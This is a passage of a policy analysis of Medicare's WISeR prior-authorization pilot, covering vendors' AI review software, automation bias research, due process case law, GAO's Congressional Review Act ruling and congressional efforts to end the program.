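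As Common Dreams' headline says, the public hadn't known about this relationship, because CMS had declined to publish the applications. The quoted passages don't show whether the "infrastructure" Palantir provides in Arizona is a database that stores patients' files, a tool that moves them between computer systems, or a model that judges whether a request meets Medicare's rules. The phrase about AI-driven decision-making describes what Palantir offers customers in general, so it isn't evidence that Palantir's software recommends denials in WISeR.

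Applicants wrote that Aetna, Cigna, Humana and Blue Shield of California use Palantir's products for purposes such as "secure data integration and decision support," according to the Center. The applicants were describing a partner's other customers in a sales document, and the Center itself calls these statements claims. They are a good reason to ask the insurers what they use the products for, but they have no direct bearing on how anyone reviews a Medicare patient's request in Arizona.

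Common Dreams' article includes no response from Palantir, Zyter or CMS, and none of the three appears to have publicly explained Palantir's role. The agreement between Zyter and Palantir would be the most useful document, because it should specify what Palantir's software does and which patient data it can access.

### What nobody outside can check

Besides the missing tests of the vendors' systems, little is known about the data that vendors used to train them, as EFF points out.

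Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, an article about a study in the journal *Health Affairs*, warns that algorithms trained on insurers' past coverage decisions will lock in the flaws of those decisions. The researchers also found that many insurers lack robust ways to monitor the accuracy and bias of their AI tools.

This is a particular concern for WISeR because several of its vendors also work for Medicare Advantage plans. Rep. DelBene's office cites a 2022 inspector general's report that such plans had used prior authorization to deny services that met Medicare's coverage guidelines. A vendor that trained its software on those denials could bring the same mistakes into traditional Medicare. It is unknown whether any of the six vendors did so. A vendor could avoid most of the problem by having independent clinicians label the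 training cases, or by programming Medicare's written criteria directly into the software.

The records also don't show how often clinicians disagree with the software or how long they spend on a case. The number of denials gives a rough idea of their workload. Two vendors issued more than 20,000 denials between 5 January and 30 March, or about 330 each working day. If each denial took 20 minutes, the two companies would have needed about 14 full-time clinicians. At five minutes each, they would have needed three or four. These estimates leave out the time clinicians spent on files they approved.

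CMS could reveal a lot by publishing the number of reviewing clinicians and the hours they work, without anyone having to disclose how the software operates. If four people handled 20,000 denials, they could not have read most of the files closely. Lack of time would be a poor explanation for bad decisions if there were 40 reviewers.

The rate at which clinicians disagree with the software would be harder to interpret. A low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that clinicians accept whatever it recommends. A vendor could tell the difference by slipping in test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many its clinicians catch.

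### Is a human in the loop enough?

CMS's main answer to fears about AI is its rule that clinicians decide every denial, using "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures," as The Dispute Index quotes it. EFF replies that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough" to protect patients. TechTarget reports that EFF thinks this protection depends on whether reviewers have enough time to evaluate requests and the authority to overrule the AI.

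The worry behind this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough. EFF wrote in September that research has shown AI recommendations often influence human decisions, and experiments with doctors support that.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

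*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians an image of what the model had based its answer on made no significant difference to the harm from the biased model. A vendor therefore can't assume that adding an explanation to each recommendation will make its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

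In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 people, including 1,345 civil servants in the last one. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. People may therefore defer to advice in general, and a nurse's preliminary note might sway a clinician just as easily. But a software error can affect more requests than a nurse's error, because it can recur in every similar request in a state.

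None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers. A WISeR clinician checks a file against a written policy, so mistakes may be easier to spot than in a difficult diagnosis. Vendors' software may also be wrong much less often than the advice in the experiments, but people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to keep looking for one. The studies make EFF's "probably" reasonable, but they can't show how often it happens in WISeR.

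Reviewers need information as well as time and authority. The UK data protection regulator's similar test for AI in hiring requires a reviewer to have the authority, information and genuine capacity to change the outcome before it takes effect, according to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026). Clicking "approve" on a list without independent analysis doesn't meet that test. The regulator doesn't oversee Medicare, but its test fits the problem well. A WISeR clinician with plenty of time could still confirm a wrong denial if the screen showed only the software's summary and the missing pain score was on page 40 of the original file.

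CMS's rule gives clinicians the formal authority to determine the result, but they may not feel free to use it. They work for companies that earn money from denials, and it isn't known whether any vendor sets speed targets for them or questions reviewers who approve too many requests.

A clinician's name on a denial is weak evidence that anyone studied the file. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes reviewers at large health plans who concentrate on the most complex cases and approve the rest of the AI's recommendations in a batch, while the system records a name and a time for each one. The article presents the views of CureIS Healthcare, a vendor in this market, and isn't about WISeR.

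The approval rates in Texas are one hint that reviewers did more than agree with Cohere's software. If the software approved 62% of requests by itself and people raised the total to 84%, reviewers approved about 58% of the requests left to them. That would be odd if they were simply denying every referral. It doesn't prove that they overruled the software, though, because the software may have referred those cases without recommending anything.

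### How software that only approves can affect denials

The 62% figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cohere's promise that its technology never denies care, or with CMS's rule, because people may have reviewed every request that the software didn't approve. HEALTH CARE un-covered presents the figure and the promise as if they conflict.

The software would still influence who gets denied, because only the requests it doesn't approve can be denied. Suppose two groups of clinics each send 500 requests, and 450 from each group meet Medicare's rules. The first group sends neat electronic records and the second sends faxes. The software makes no wrong approvals, but it approves 400 valid requests from the first group and only 200 from the second, because it can't read the others reliably.

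The clinicians then see 50 valid requests from the first group and 250 from the second. If they wrongly deny one in ten, the first group gets 5 wrongful denials and the second gets 25. The patients whose clinics used fax machines get five times as many wrongful denials, even though a person made every decision and the clinicians treated both groups alike.

These numbers are invented, but they show why auditing denials alone isn't enough. CMS would also need to know which requests the software approves automatically, and whether the automatic approval rate differs between groups of patients with equally strong cases. For example, small rural clinics might get fewer automatic approvals if they rely more on fax, and so might patients whose records come from several hospitals.

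The software can affect the review more directly if it summarizes the file, highlights a missing item or suggests an answer. A clinician who first reads "no evidence of failed physical therapy" may search for that evidence less thoroughly than one who starts with the file. Vendors could reduce this risk by having clinicians form their own view before they see the software's output, but the extra time would reduce the efficiency that CMS wants from AI.

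### Did AI cause the failures?

Most of the failures in the records could have happened in a program without AI, although EFF presents the records as evidence about an "AI experiment."

| Reported failure | Likely cause | Could AI have contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio: portal still closed after two deadlines | Unfinished software | Not by misjudging requests |
| Arizona: no decision letters sent | Fault in the system for sending letters | Unlikely |
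| New Jersey: 459 cases without a letter | Backlog in reviews or in letters | Possibly, if slow software held up reviews |
| Washington: blank or incomplete letters | Fault in producing letters, or missing tracking numbers | Possibly, if AI drafted the letters |
| Washington: questionable pattern of denials | Strict or mistaken reviews, or poor paperwork | Yes, but nothing released so far shows that it did |

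Zyter told CMS that its technical problems did not affect clinical review. If that is true, Zyter's AI did not cause the missing letters in Arizona.

While Innovaccer approved every request in Ohio, its AI could not have caused a wrongful denial. Any delays in that period must also have had a cause other than the AI, such as the wait for a tracking number.

Providers' complaints in Washington are often just as mundane. Virtix Health published questions in which they ask why they have to send everything again when they resubmit, why they can't correct a mistyped ID number on a dismissed request, and why the portal doesn't let them sort approved cases from denied ones. Virtix answered the first question by saying it was testing a way to carry earlier records forward. Better portal design would fix all three problems without any change to the AI.

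AI is still relevant to these delays. CMS chose companies for their technology and expected it to make reviews faster. The vendors then had to connect new systems to Medicare's old ones in a few months. In its guide, CMS tells vendors to test those connections before using them. That is sensible, but it doesn't check whether the software reads a patient's file correctly. Even where no algorithm made a bad judgment, many of the connections that broke were there because CMS had decided to use outside technology companies.

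The strongest candidate for an AI error comes from outside EFF's records. James Webb, the Tulsa radiologist, said a denial was based on numbness that his notes had ruled out. Software that picks out the word "numbness" and misses the "no" would make this mistake, but a tired person skimming the notes could make it too.

Under CMS's rule, a clinician had to confirm that denial. The clinician either failed to catch a software error that the notes contradicted four times or made the mistake alone. CMS could find out which by asking Humata, the vendor for Oklahoma, what its system extracted from Webb's notes and what the clinician saw before signing.

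## What legal limits does EFF want, and what does the law already require?

Patients have no clear legal right to learn that a request failed because software misread their record. No federal rule requires insurers to disclose that an algorithm influenced a denial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*, and CMS doesn't appear to have set such a rule for WISeR's vendors.

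In its October post, as quoted in The Dispute Index, EFF asked Congress to "place greater legal limits on the use of automated decision-making in Medicare." EFF argues generally that automated decisions about benefits and rights can create problems of bias, due process and accountability. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure when the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Accountability suffers when an agency, its vendor and the vendor's software supplier can blame one another. EFF objects to WISeR specifically because CMS handed decisions to private companies without enough disclosure or testing.

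### How specific is the demand?

In its request, EFF does not specify which limits Congress should impose or which systems they should cover. EFF has elsewhere described automated decision-making as the use of data and rules or models to make or support decisions. A law that broad would cover both a simple check of a Medicare number and a model that reads doctors' notes.

Edwards and Machledt, who write about Medicaid for the National Health Law Program, also include simple systems in their definition, with good reason. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how programmers built wrong rules into public-benefits systems, usually by mistake, and how those systems cut people's benefits without explanation. But Congress would need lighter rules for a look-up than for a judgment about whether a patient's physical therapy failed.

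EFF's web page *Algorithmic decision making* calls for transparency, due process for the people affected, and assessments of bias and other harms. EFF wants any government system that supports an important decision to be "interpretable, explainable and auditable," and says many popular kinds of AI don't meet that standard. The page doesn't specify how an agency would measure any of these three qualities.

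In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, EFF proposed that agencies publish their plans and take public comments before adopting a decision-making tool. EFF also wanted the government to favor open-source tools, because outsiders can examine them. CMS announced WISeR in a notice and does not appear to have held a formal comment period. A comment period might have made the doctors' concerns about the timetable public earlier, though CMS could still have rejected them.

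EFF went much further in February 2026, arguing in *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* that AI should never be part of a decision about whether to deny someone medical care or other important government benefits. Read literally, that would rule out even software that only approves requests, because the software determines which requests are left for a clinician to deny. EFF's October request for "limits" suggests that it would accept some use of AI in Medicare, so a bill could not follow both positions.

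Matthew Guariglia, who co-wrote the October post, testified to a House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity in June. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), he argued that governments should not adopt powerful technologies without strong safeguards, and warned that officials "rubber-stamp" AI conclusions. His specific requests concerned surveillance and government secrecy, not Medicare. He also opposed limits on which AI models companies may release, so EFF's objection is mainly to how the government uses AI.

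### Protections that WISeR patients don't share

A federal rule addresses part of EFF's concern for Medicare Advantage patients. Since 2024, their insurers have had to base medical necessity decisions on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS told insurers that an algorithm may assist them but can't decide coverage using a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.

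That regulation covers Medicare Advantage organizations, so it doesn't apply to a WISeR vendor, even one that also reviews requests for those insurers. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *WISeR Under Scrutiny* that a 2024 federal rule bars denials based solely on AI in traditional Medicare too. If the firm means this regulation, that description is too broad.

Since January 2026, most public-sector health plans have had seven days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, according to Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*. WISeR sets shorter deadlines for its vendors, with three days for an ordinary request and two days for an urgent one.

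Several states have passed laws on AI and insurance, according to Crowell & Moring. Maryland and Nebraska bar insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm. Arizona, one of the states in WISeR, requires clinical staff to review every prior authorization denial individually. Medical directors there must use independent judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source." California and Illinois have older laws that require clinicians to assess each case.

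These laws govern insurers, and states generally can't regulate how the federal government runs its own programs. Arizona's law therefore probably doesn't bind Zyter when it reviews requests for CMS, though no court appears to have ruled on this. If so, patients in Phoenix with traditional Medicare have to rely on CMS's rules for its vendors, without the right to an individual review that state law gives privately insured patients.

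### What binds CMS and its vendors?

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the results, train the system's operators, keep human oversight, and offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026, three months after WISeR began, to comply.

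If the memorandum is still in force, there is a good argument that it covers WISeR, because it extends to AI that others use on an agency's behalf and the vendors review requests for CMS. CMS could answer that each denial rests mainly on the clinician's judgment rather than the software's output. But under the memorandum, human oversight doesn't automatically take a system out of the high-impact category. CMS might also rely on a waiver or on the memorandum's exemption for small, short pilots, though a six-year program covering six whole states would not fit that exemption well.

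It isn't known whether CMS has applied the memorandum to WISeR's software. EFF's inventory lists no impact assessment, waiver or decision about whether the software is high-impact, though CMS may have one that it hasn't released. The health department also has to publish an inventory of its AI uses, which would be a natural place to explain how it classified the software. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a patient probably couldn't sue to enforce it, and a later White House could withdraw it.

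The participation agreements bind the vendors more directly, but patients aren't parties to them and probably can't enforce them. CMS can also change its requirements, particularly when the second agreement period starts in 2029. A statute would give patients protections that CMS couldn't drop on its own.

Medicare's appeals process gives patients and providers enforceable rights. It has five levels. The MAC reviews the claim again, and then a separate contractor reviews it. Later appeals go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and, if enough money is at stake, a federal court. Reviewers at each level mainly decide whether Medicare should pay the claim. A patient can therefore win without anyone discovering that the software made a mistake, and the same mistake can affect other patients.

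Suing over the program's design is harder. The law that lets CMS test new ways to pay for care bars courts from reviewing choices such as a test's scope, elements and participants. Someone who objects to paying vendors a share of savings would therefore struggle to challenge that in court, unless they could raise a constitutional claim. This is a practical reason for EFF to appeal to Congress.

### Would WISeR pass a due process test?

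In recommendations on government use of automated systems, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that a government decision is fair only if a person can challenge it effectively. They add that the Constitution often requires this as part of due process. How much procedure due process requires depends on the case.

The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that more procedure would prevent, and what burden the extra procedure would place on the government. It ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for the decision and that he could have a full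 hearing later and recover any money owed.

No court appears to have applied this test to WISeR. The arguments in the table are inferences about what each side might say.

| Factor | For a patient | For CMS |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient could lose | Months of mobility or freedom from pain, which a later payment can't restore | The treatments are typically elective, and the pilot excludes emergencies |
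| Risk of mistakes | Blank letters, questionable denials and no published tests of the software | Written coverage rules, unlimited resubmissions and calls with clinicians |
| Cost of more procedure | One independent test of the software could protect thousands of patients | Hearings before treatment would be slow and expensive |

The patient's best argument is that Eldridge could recover the benefits he had lost, but a patient under WISeR can appeal only after having the treatment. Patients who can't afford to risk the bill therefore never get an appeal. CMS's best argument is that resubmission is quick and informal, though this is weaker when the vendor answers late or leaves out its reasons.

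CMS could also argue that the patient has no constitutional claim yet. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), injured employees challenged Pennsylvania's workers' compensation system, which let insurers withhold payment for treatment while a private reviewer examined it. The Supreme Court held that the employees had no protected right to payment until they showed the treatment was reasonable and necessary. Medicare patients waiting for authorization are in a similar position. But the Pennsylvania insurers were private companies, while WISeR's vendors work for a federal agency.

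*Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) is closer to WISeR in another way, because it concerned private companies that handled Medicare claims. When patients disputed a decision on outpatient care, a hearing officer chosen by the insurance company that processed the claim made the final decision. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. It presumed the officers were impartial, and noted that the companies paid claims with federal money and that the government paid the officers' salaries. Neither the companies nor the officers had an obvious financial reason to reject a claim.

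Unlike the officers in *McClure*, WISeR's vendors have a financial stake in their decisions, since they earn a share of the estimated saving. A patient could use that difference to argue that the vendors aren't impartial enough. That argument is weaker because vendors make only the initial decision, while the officers' decisions were final. Courts generally demand less impartiality when an independent judge can later reverse the decision. But a vendor's denial will be the last decision for a patient who can't risk the cost of treatment, so *McClure* doesn't settle the question in CMS's favor.

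The third case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerned a budgeting tool that Idaho used to decide how much Medicaid would spend on care for adults with developmental disabilities. When some people's budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to reveal how the tool's formula worked, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit forced disclosure, which showed that the state had built the tool on badly flawed data. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the program violated due process and ordered the state to test the tool regularly.

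*K.W.* supports EFF's argument that people can't properly challenge a decision if they don't know how the government reached it. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a report on lawsuits of this kind, also argues that companies' ownership claims shouldn't keep that information from patients. But in Idaho's program the formula itself set the amount, whereas WISeR's vendors apply published coverage rules, so a doctor can compare a denial with the written policy without seeing any code.

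The blank letters in Washington and the missing letters in Arizona are therefore the strongest comparison with Idaho. A patient who gets no reason can't contest the decision, whether or not AI was involved. A court could order better letters without deciding whether the software is lawful.

### Which failures would new limits have prevented?

The records strongly support requiring independent testing before launch. A law that required a vendor to pass a trial run with doctors' offices before starting would have delayed the launch in Ohio, where Innovaccer had warned that it wasn't ready. In Arizona, following one test request to the end should have revealed that no letter was issued.

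The accuracy tests EFF asked about might have caught a model that misread medical notes, but they wouldn't have found a broken portal or an unsent letter. To catch those problems, Congress would need to require a trial of the whole process as well as the AI. pharmaphorum's *Harnessing AI to make Medicare more efficient, fair, and patient-centred* proposes testing before use and continued checks for declining performance. The continued checks would help when a vendor changes its software or clinics change how they write their notes.

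Disclosure would mostly have shortened the failures. If CMS had published weekly counts of the letters each vendor sent, doctors in Arizona would have seen that their state's total was zero throughout January. They could then have reported the problem with proof that it was statewide. Regular figures would also have let the public check what CMS told Congress about response times.

Individual patients need a different kind of disclosure. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants insurers to give detailed clinical reasons for each denial and to be more open about their algorithms, Undark reports. A good rule for WISeR would require the vendor to identify the passage in the record that led to the denial. James Webb, the Tulsa radiologist, could then have pointed to the words "no numbness." Pharmaphorum also proposes a general fact sheet about the model, but that would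 help researchers more than it would have helped Webb.

Requiring that human reviewers have real authority would more directly address Webb's complaint and the pattern of denials that CMS questioned in Washington. A law could require clinicians to read the relevant original records before denying a request, and bar vendors from punishing reviewers who approve too many. Before the launch, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) criticized the administration for not explaining what human review of AI denials would look like.

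One bill in Congress already takes this approach for insurers. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Doctors Not AI Act in the House on 1 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The bill would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess a patient's case independently before an insurer could deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers would also have to record the use of AI and tell patients whether it contributed to a denial. It isn't clear that the bill would cover WISeR's vendors, which review requests for the government rather than as insurers. Asking Congress to add "and Medicare contractors" to a bill like this would be a more precise demand than the one EFF made in October.

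A duty to judge independently is hard to enforce if the only evidence is a clinician's signature. CMS could check compliance by recording which pages clinicians open and for how long, and by planting test cases with wrong recommendations. Even then, the requirement would not have helped patients in Arizona whose letters never arrived.

There is no proof that money influenced a decision, so we can't be sure that a ban on pay tied to denials would have prevented any of the failures in the records. The case for the ban is that such pay could encourage wrongful denials. With a fixed fee per review, CMS would need fewer safeguards against them. The ban is also the easiest limit to write and enforce, because people can read a payment formula without understanding the software.

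The effect of a ban on AI denials depends on its wording. CMS already forbids vendors to issue a denial without a clinician, so a law with the same rule would make that protection harder to undo but wouldn't have prevented any known failure. EFF's February position would keep AI out of the decision entirely. That would have prevented Webb's denial if software caused the error, but no one has shown that it did.

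A broad ban might still reduce denials. InsuranceNewsNet reports that health economists who looked at WISeR's first weeks concluded from earlier evidence that AI-aided prior authorization leads to more denials than human review alone. WISeR's first months can't confirm this because every vendor was expected to use technology, leaving no comparison group with only human reviewers.

*Humans in the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy & Technology report on benefits systems, recommends first asking whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. For WISeR, the answer could differ by task. Software that approves complete, straightforward requests saves everyone time, and a wrong approval costs Medicare money but doesn't keep a patient from care. Software that suggests a reason to deny a request can lead a clinician into a mistake that harms the patient. Congress could allow these automatic approvals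 and prohibit software from suggesting reasons for denial, but it would still need to check that the approvals don't favor clinics with tidier records.

### What would the limits cost?

A full ban on AI would slow approvals. In Texas, the software may have approved 62% of requests by itself, leaving 38% for clinicians. If clinicians had to read every request, they would handle about 2.6 times as many. The extra requests would probably be easier, so the work wouldn't grow quite as much, but vendors were already missing deadlines even with the software.

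One drawback of delaying the launch several months for testing is that nobody stops useless or fraudulent treatment in advance during that time. According to Hanson, CMS cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending, but prior authorization for 13 services could prevent only a small fraction of that waste. CMS could also have kept using its existing contractors to review suspicious claims while the vendors finished their software.

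Rules that slow fraud detection have a downside, because fraud takes money from the program and can expose patients to needless procedures. But automated enforcement has also done serious harm. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes government agencies around the world using algorithms that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefits fraud, leading to bankruptcies and lost jobs. A WISeR denial isn't an accusation of fraud against the patient, so the harm is different, but a mistaken denial also harms someone who did nothing wrong.

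Vendors could object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help dishonest clinics game the software. Such clinics might exploit a list of the exact phrases that trigger an approval, but error rates, decision times and staffing levels would give them little help. The coverage criteria are already public, so a dishonest clinic knows what it needs to claim. For the most sensitive material, Congress could let an independent laboratory test the software in private and publish only the results.

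A ban on paying vendors a share of savings would remove their reward for finding waste. If CMS paid them a fee per review instead, they might approve too much or review too quickly. CMS could limit that by auditing approvals as well as denials and paying more for accurate work. It would also have to pay for reviews in months when they saved nothing, a risk the vendors carry today.

CMS's main answer to EFF is that clinicians already decide every recommendation not to pay. A law requiring them to exercise independent judgment would add little to vendors' costs beyond some record-keeping if they already do so. Otherwise, vendors would have to pay for the review that CMS has told patients they are getting.

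## How have Congress and Medicare responded?

Democrats in Congress had been trying to stop WISeR for more than a year when EFF asked Congress for legal limits in October 2026. In September 2025, 18 Democratic senators urged CMS to hold off until it had fully analyzed how the pilot would affect patients' access to care. They asked why it had picked those six states, how it would use AI, and why it had skipped the usual public comment period. CMS still had not answered by May 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background paper supporting repeal.

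### The SMARTER Care Act

The Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act, the most direct attempt to end the pilot, would bar the health department, which includes CMS, from running WISeR or any substantially similar model in Medicare. Rep. Suzan DelBene of Washington introduced it in the House on 7 November 2025, and Senators Patty Murray, Ron Wyden and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a Senate version in December. By May the Senate bill had 17 more sponsors, all Democrats, and 22 organizations had endorsed it.

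DelBene argued that the administration had "publicly admitted that prior authorization is harmful" and was expanding it anyway, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Democrats Move to Stop the WISeR Model*. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and CMS's Mehmet Oz had pledged to reduce the number of services that need prior authorization in private insurance. But someone could consistently think that private insurers require approval for far too many treatments and that traditional Medicare, which requires it for very few, should require it for 13 more. Another sponsor, Mark Pocan, said that prior authorization in traditional Medicare "will kill seniors," though so far there is evidence only of pain and delay.

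The main argument against the bill is that Medicare would lose a way to prevent waste, and patients could keep receiving risky procedures that don't help them. Congress.wiki's *Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act of 2025* (2025) lists both drawbacks and records no progress on the House bill since its introduction.

### Why GAO ruled against CMS

Two weeks before the launch, four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether CMS's announcement of WISeR counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

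That 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it. In the Senate, 30 members can force a resolution of disapproval out of committee, and a simple majority can pass it, while most other bills need 60 votes. A minority party can therefore force a vote that the majority's leaders might prefer to avoid.

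CMS published its notice about WISeR on 1 July 2025 but never formally submitted it to Congress. The health department told GAO that the notice was only guidance, and that the Congressional Review Act doesn't apply to guidance. GAO rejected that argument in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (12 May 2026). The law defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. CMS's notice set out a new review process that would start six months later, so it met the definition whatever CMS called it. GAO had rejected the same argument from the same department in 2012, in a case about welfare programs.

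The law exempts procedural rules that don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. The department made a better argument under this exemption, saying that its pilots are voluntary and that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage and payment requirements unchanged.

GAO answered that participation is "largely involuntary" for providers, because the vendor reviews the case either way. It also found that CMS had in effect moved the decision from the MACs to the vendors, because a MAC must follow the vendor's decision. GAO relied partly on a 1982 case in which Medicare made some home health agencies send their claims to contractors instead of the health secretary. A federal appeals court held that this change alone substantially affected the agencies' rights.

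Finally, GAO considered the vendors' technology and pay. It reasoned that two reviewers can apply the same coverage policy and still reach different answers, and that a reviewer who uses AI and earns a share of the savings might deny more requests than a MAC would. GAO acknowledged the rule that clinicians decide denials, and it called the pilot's ultimate effects unclear. The decision supports critics who say that WISeR isn't really optional, but GAO did not find that vendors wrongly denied care.

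The pilot kept running because GAO can't order an agency to stop. A court challenge would also be difficult, since the Congressional Review Act limits judicial review and many courts have refused to hear claims that an agency failed to submit a rule. In practice, the ruling gave opponents a 60-day window to force votes on repeal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Even if repeal passed both chambers, President Trump would have to sign the resolution against his own administration's program.

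### The Senate vote

On 16 July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up Wyden's resolution of disapproval. The Senate Press Gallery (2026) recorded it as a party-line vote. Three Republicans and one Democrat were absent, too few to change the result. Of the senators from the six pilot states, those from Arizona, New Jersey and Washington voted in favor, and those from Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas voted against.

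DelBene had introduced a matching resolution in the House in May, but the law gives a minority there no comparable way to force a vote.

Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Finance Committee, defended the pilot in the Congressional Record (2026). He argued that Medicare pays for volume rather than quality, and that vague coverage rules leave honest doctors with unpaid bills while dishonest ones exploit the gaps. Under WISeR, he said, a doctor whose claim meets the rules gets quick approval and knows payment will follow, and clinicians make the final decision when there is a problem. He accused critics of spreading misinformation and said that ending the pilot early would take a useful tool away from CMS.

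His main example was skin substitutes. Medicare spent $256 million on them in 2019, and about 40 times as much five years later. He said it didn't "even take a technological machine" to see that something was wrong. That remark also weakens his argument, because CMS didn't need AI reviewers to notice the increase.

Wyden replied that CMS had already dealt with skin substitutes by cutting what it pays for them, and that they made up less than 1% of the services under review in Washington state. The first point is good, but the second is misleading. As of March, Virtix wasn't reviewing skin substitutes in Washington, so their share was bound to be tiny. The figure also doesn't show their share in Texas or Ohio.

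Supporters can also point to waste beyond skin substitutes. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. That is well under 1% of the program's budget, and WISeR covers only some of those services. Still, preventing low-value services would spare patients procedures that carry risks and have little benefit.

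Murray told the Senate about Joanne, a Medicare patient from Quilcene, Washington, who had a herniated disc pressing on her sciatic nerve. Joanne waited six weeks for approval of the epidural injection her doctor had prescribed. Her wait is hard to reconcile with Crapo's description of quick approvals, and by then CMS had already ordered Virtix to fix its missed deadlines. But Murray also exaggerated when she said CMS had launched WISeR without safeguards. The program has several, including the clinician rule, and the dispute is over whether they work.

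### The attempt to cut off the money

House Republicans had been far less protective of the pilot. On 9 June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending money on WISeR or on another model that brings prior authorization into traditional Medicare. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, describes the vote as unanimous in *House Appropriations Committee Votes to End WISeR Model* (2026). The committee attached the ban to the health department's 2027 spending bill and told CMS to report to Congress in fiscal year 2028 on the pilot's impact and on how the agency chose the states.

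Republicans supported a ban in a House committee, then unanimously opposed repeal in the Senate five weeks later. The type of vote may explain part of the difference. The committee adopted the ban by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, as one item in a huge bill that was far from becoming law. Senators had to vote by name on a Democratic resolution whose only purpose was to overturn a Trump administration policy. The June vote shows that some Republicans dislike the pilot, or at least don't mind losing it, but not that they would fight the White House over it.

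The ban then stalled with the rest of the spending bill. Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly existing funding levels until 11 December. The Senate approved it 90–6 on 8 August and the House 370–48 on 1 September, according to *OMB federal grant rule delayed as Congress passes continuing resolution* from HFMA, an association for health care finance staff. Neither chamber added the WISeR ban to the stopgap, so the pilot continued. The ban remained in the House's draft of the full-year bill.

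### Demands for data

In their letter of 22 June, DelBene and her colleagues also asked CMS for figures on the pilot's delays and denials, according to TELCOR's *Congressional Opposition to WISeR Model Demands Performance Data From CMS* (2026). They asked what standards CMS would use to expel a vendor, how it would judge each vendor's success, and whether it would measure the extra work for doctors' offices.

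EFF's records show that CMS already had some of the figures, in the MACs' weekly status reports. CMS may have had good reason to check them before publishing, but it could have quickly given lawmakers at least a partial answer.

On 16 September, DelBene forced a vote in the House Ways and Means Committee on an amendment that would have required the administration to release more information about WISeR. The committee rejected it, and in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she accused its Republicans of "covering up" the pilot's harms. The vote doesn't prove that motive, since members may also reject an amendment because of its wording or because it is attached to an unrelated bill. The rejection left the public dependent on EFF's lawsuit for documents that CMS had not volunteered.

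No member of Congress appears to have cited EFF's records publicly, largely because EFF published its first batch in September, after the House committee's ban, the Senate vote and the stopgap law. Lawmakers relied on hospital surveys, patients' stories and GAO's ruling. The records would have helped them. For example, Innovaccer's warning that its software wasn't ready is better evidence of a rushed launch than anything Wyden or Murray cited in July.

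### December's deadline and the new Congress

As of 6 December 2026, Congress still had to pass a new funding law by 11 December (710 WOR, *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th*, 2026). Another stopgap is the most likely result. The White House has suggested extending funding to 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, said on 5 December that he expected an extension into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

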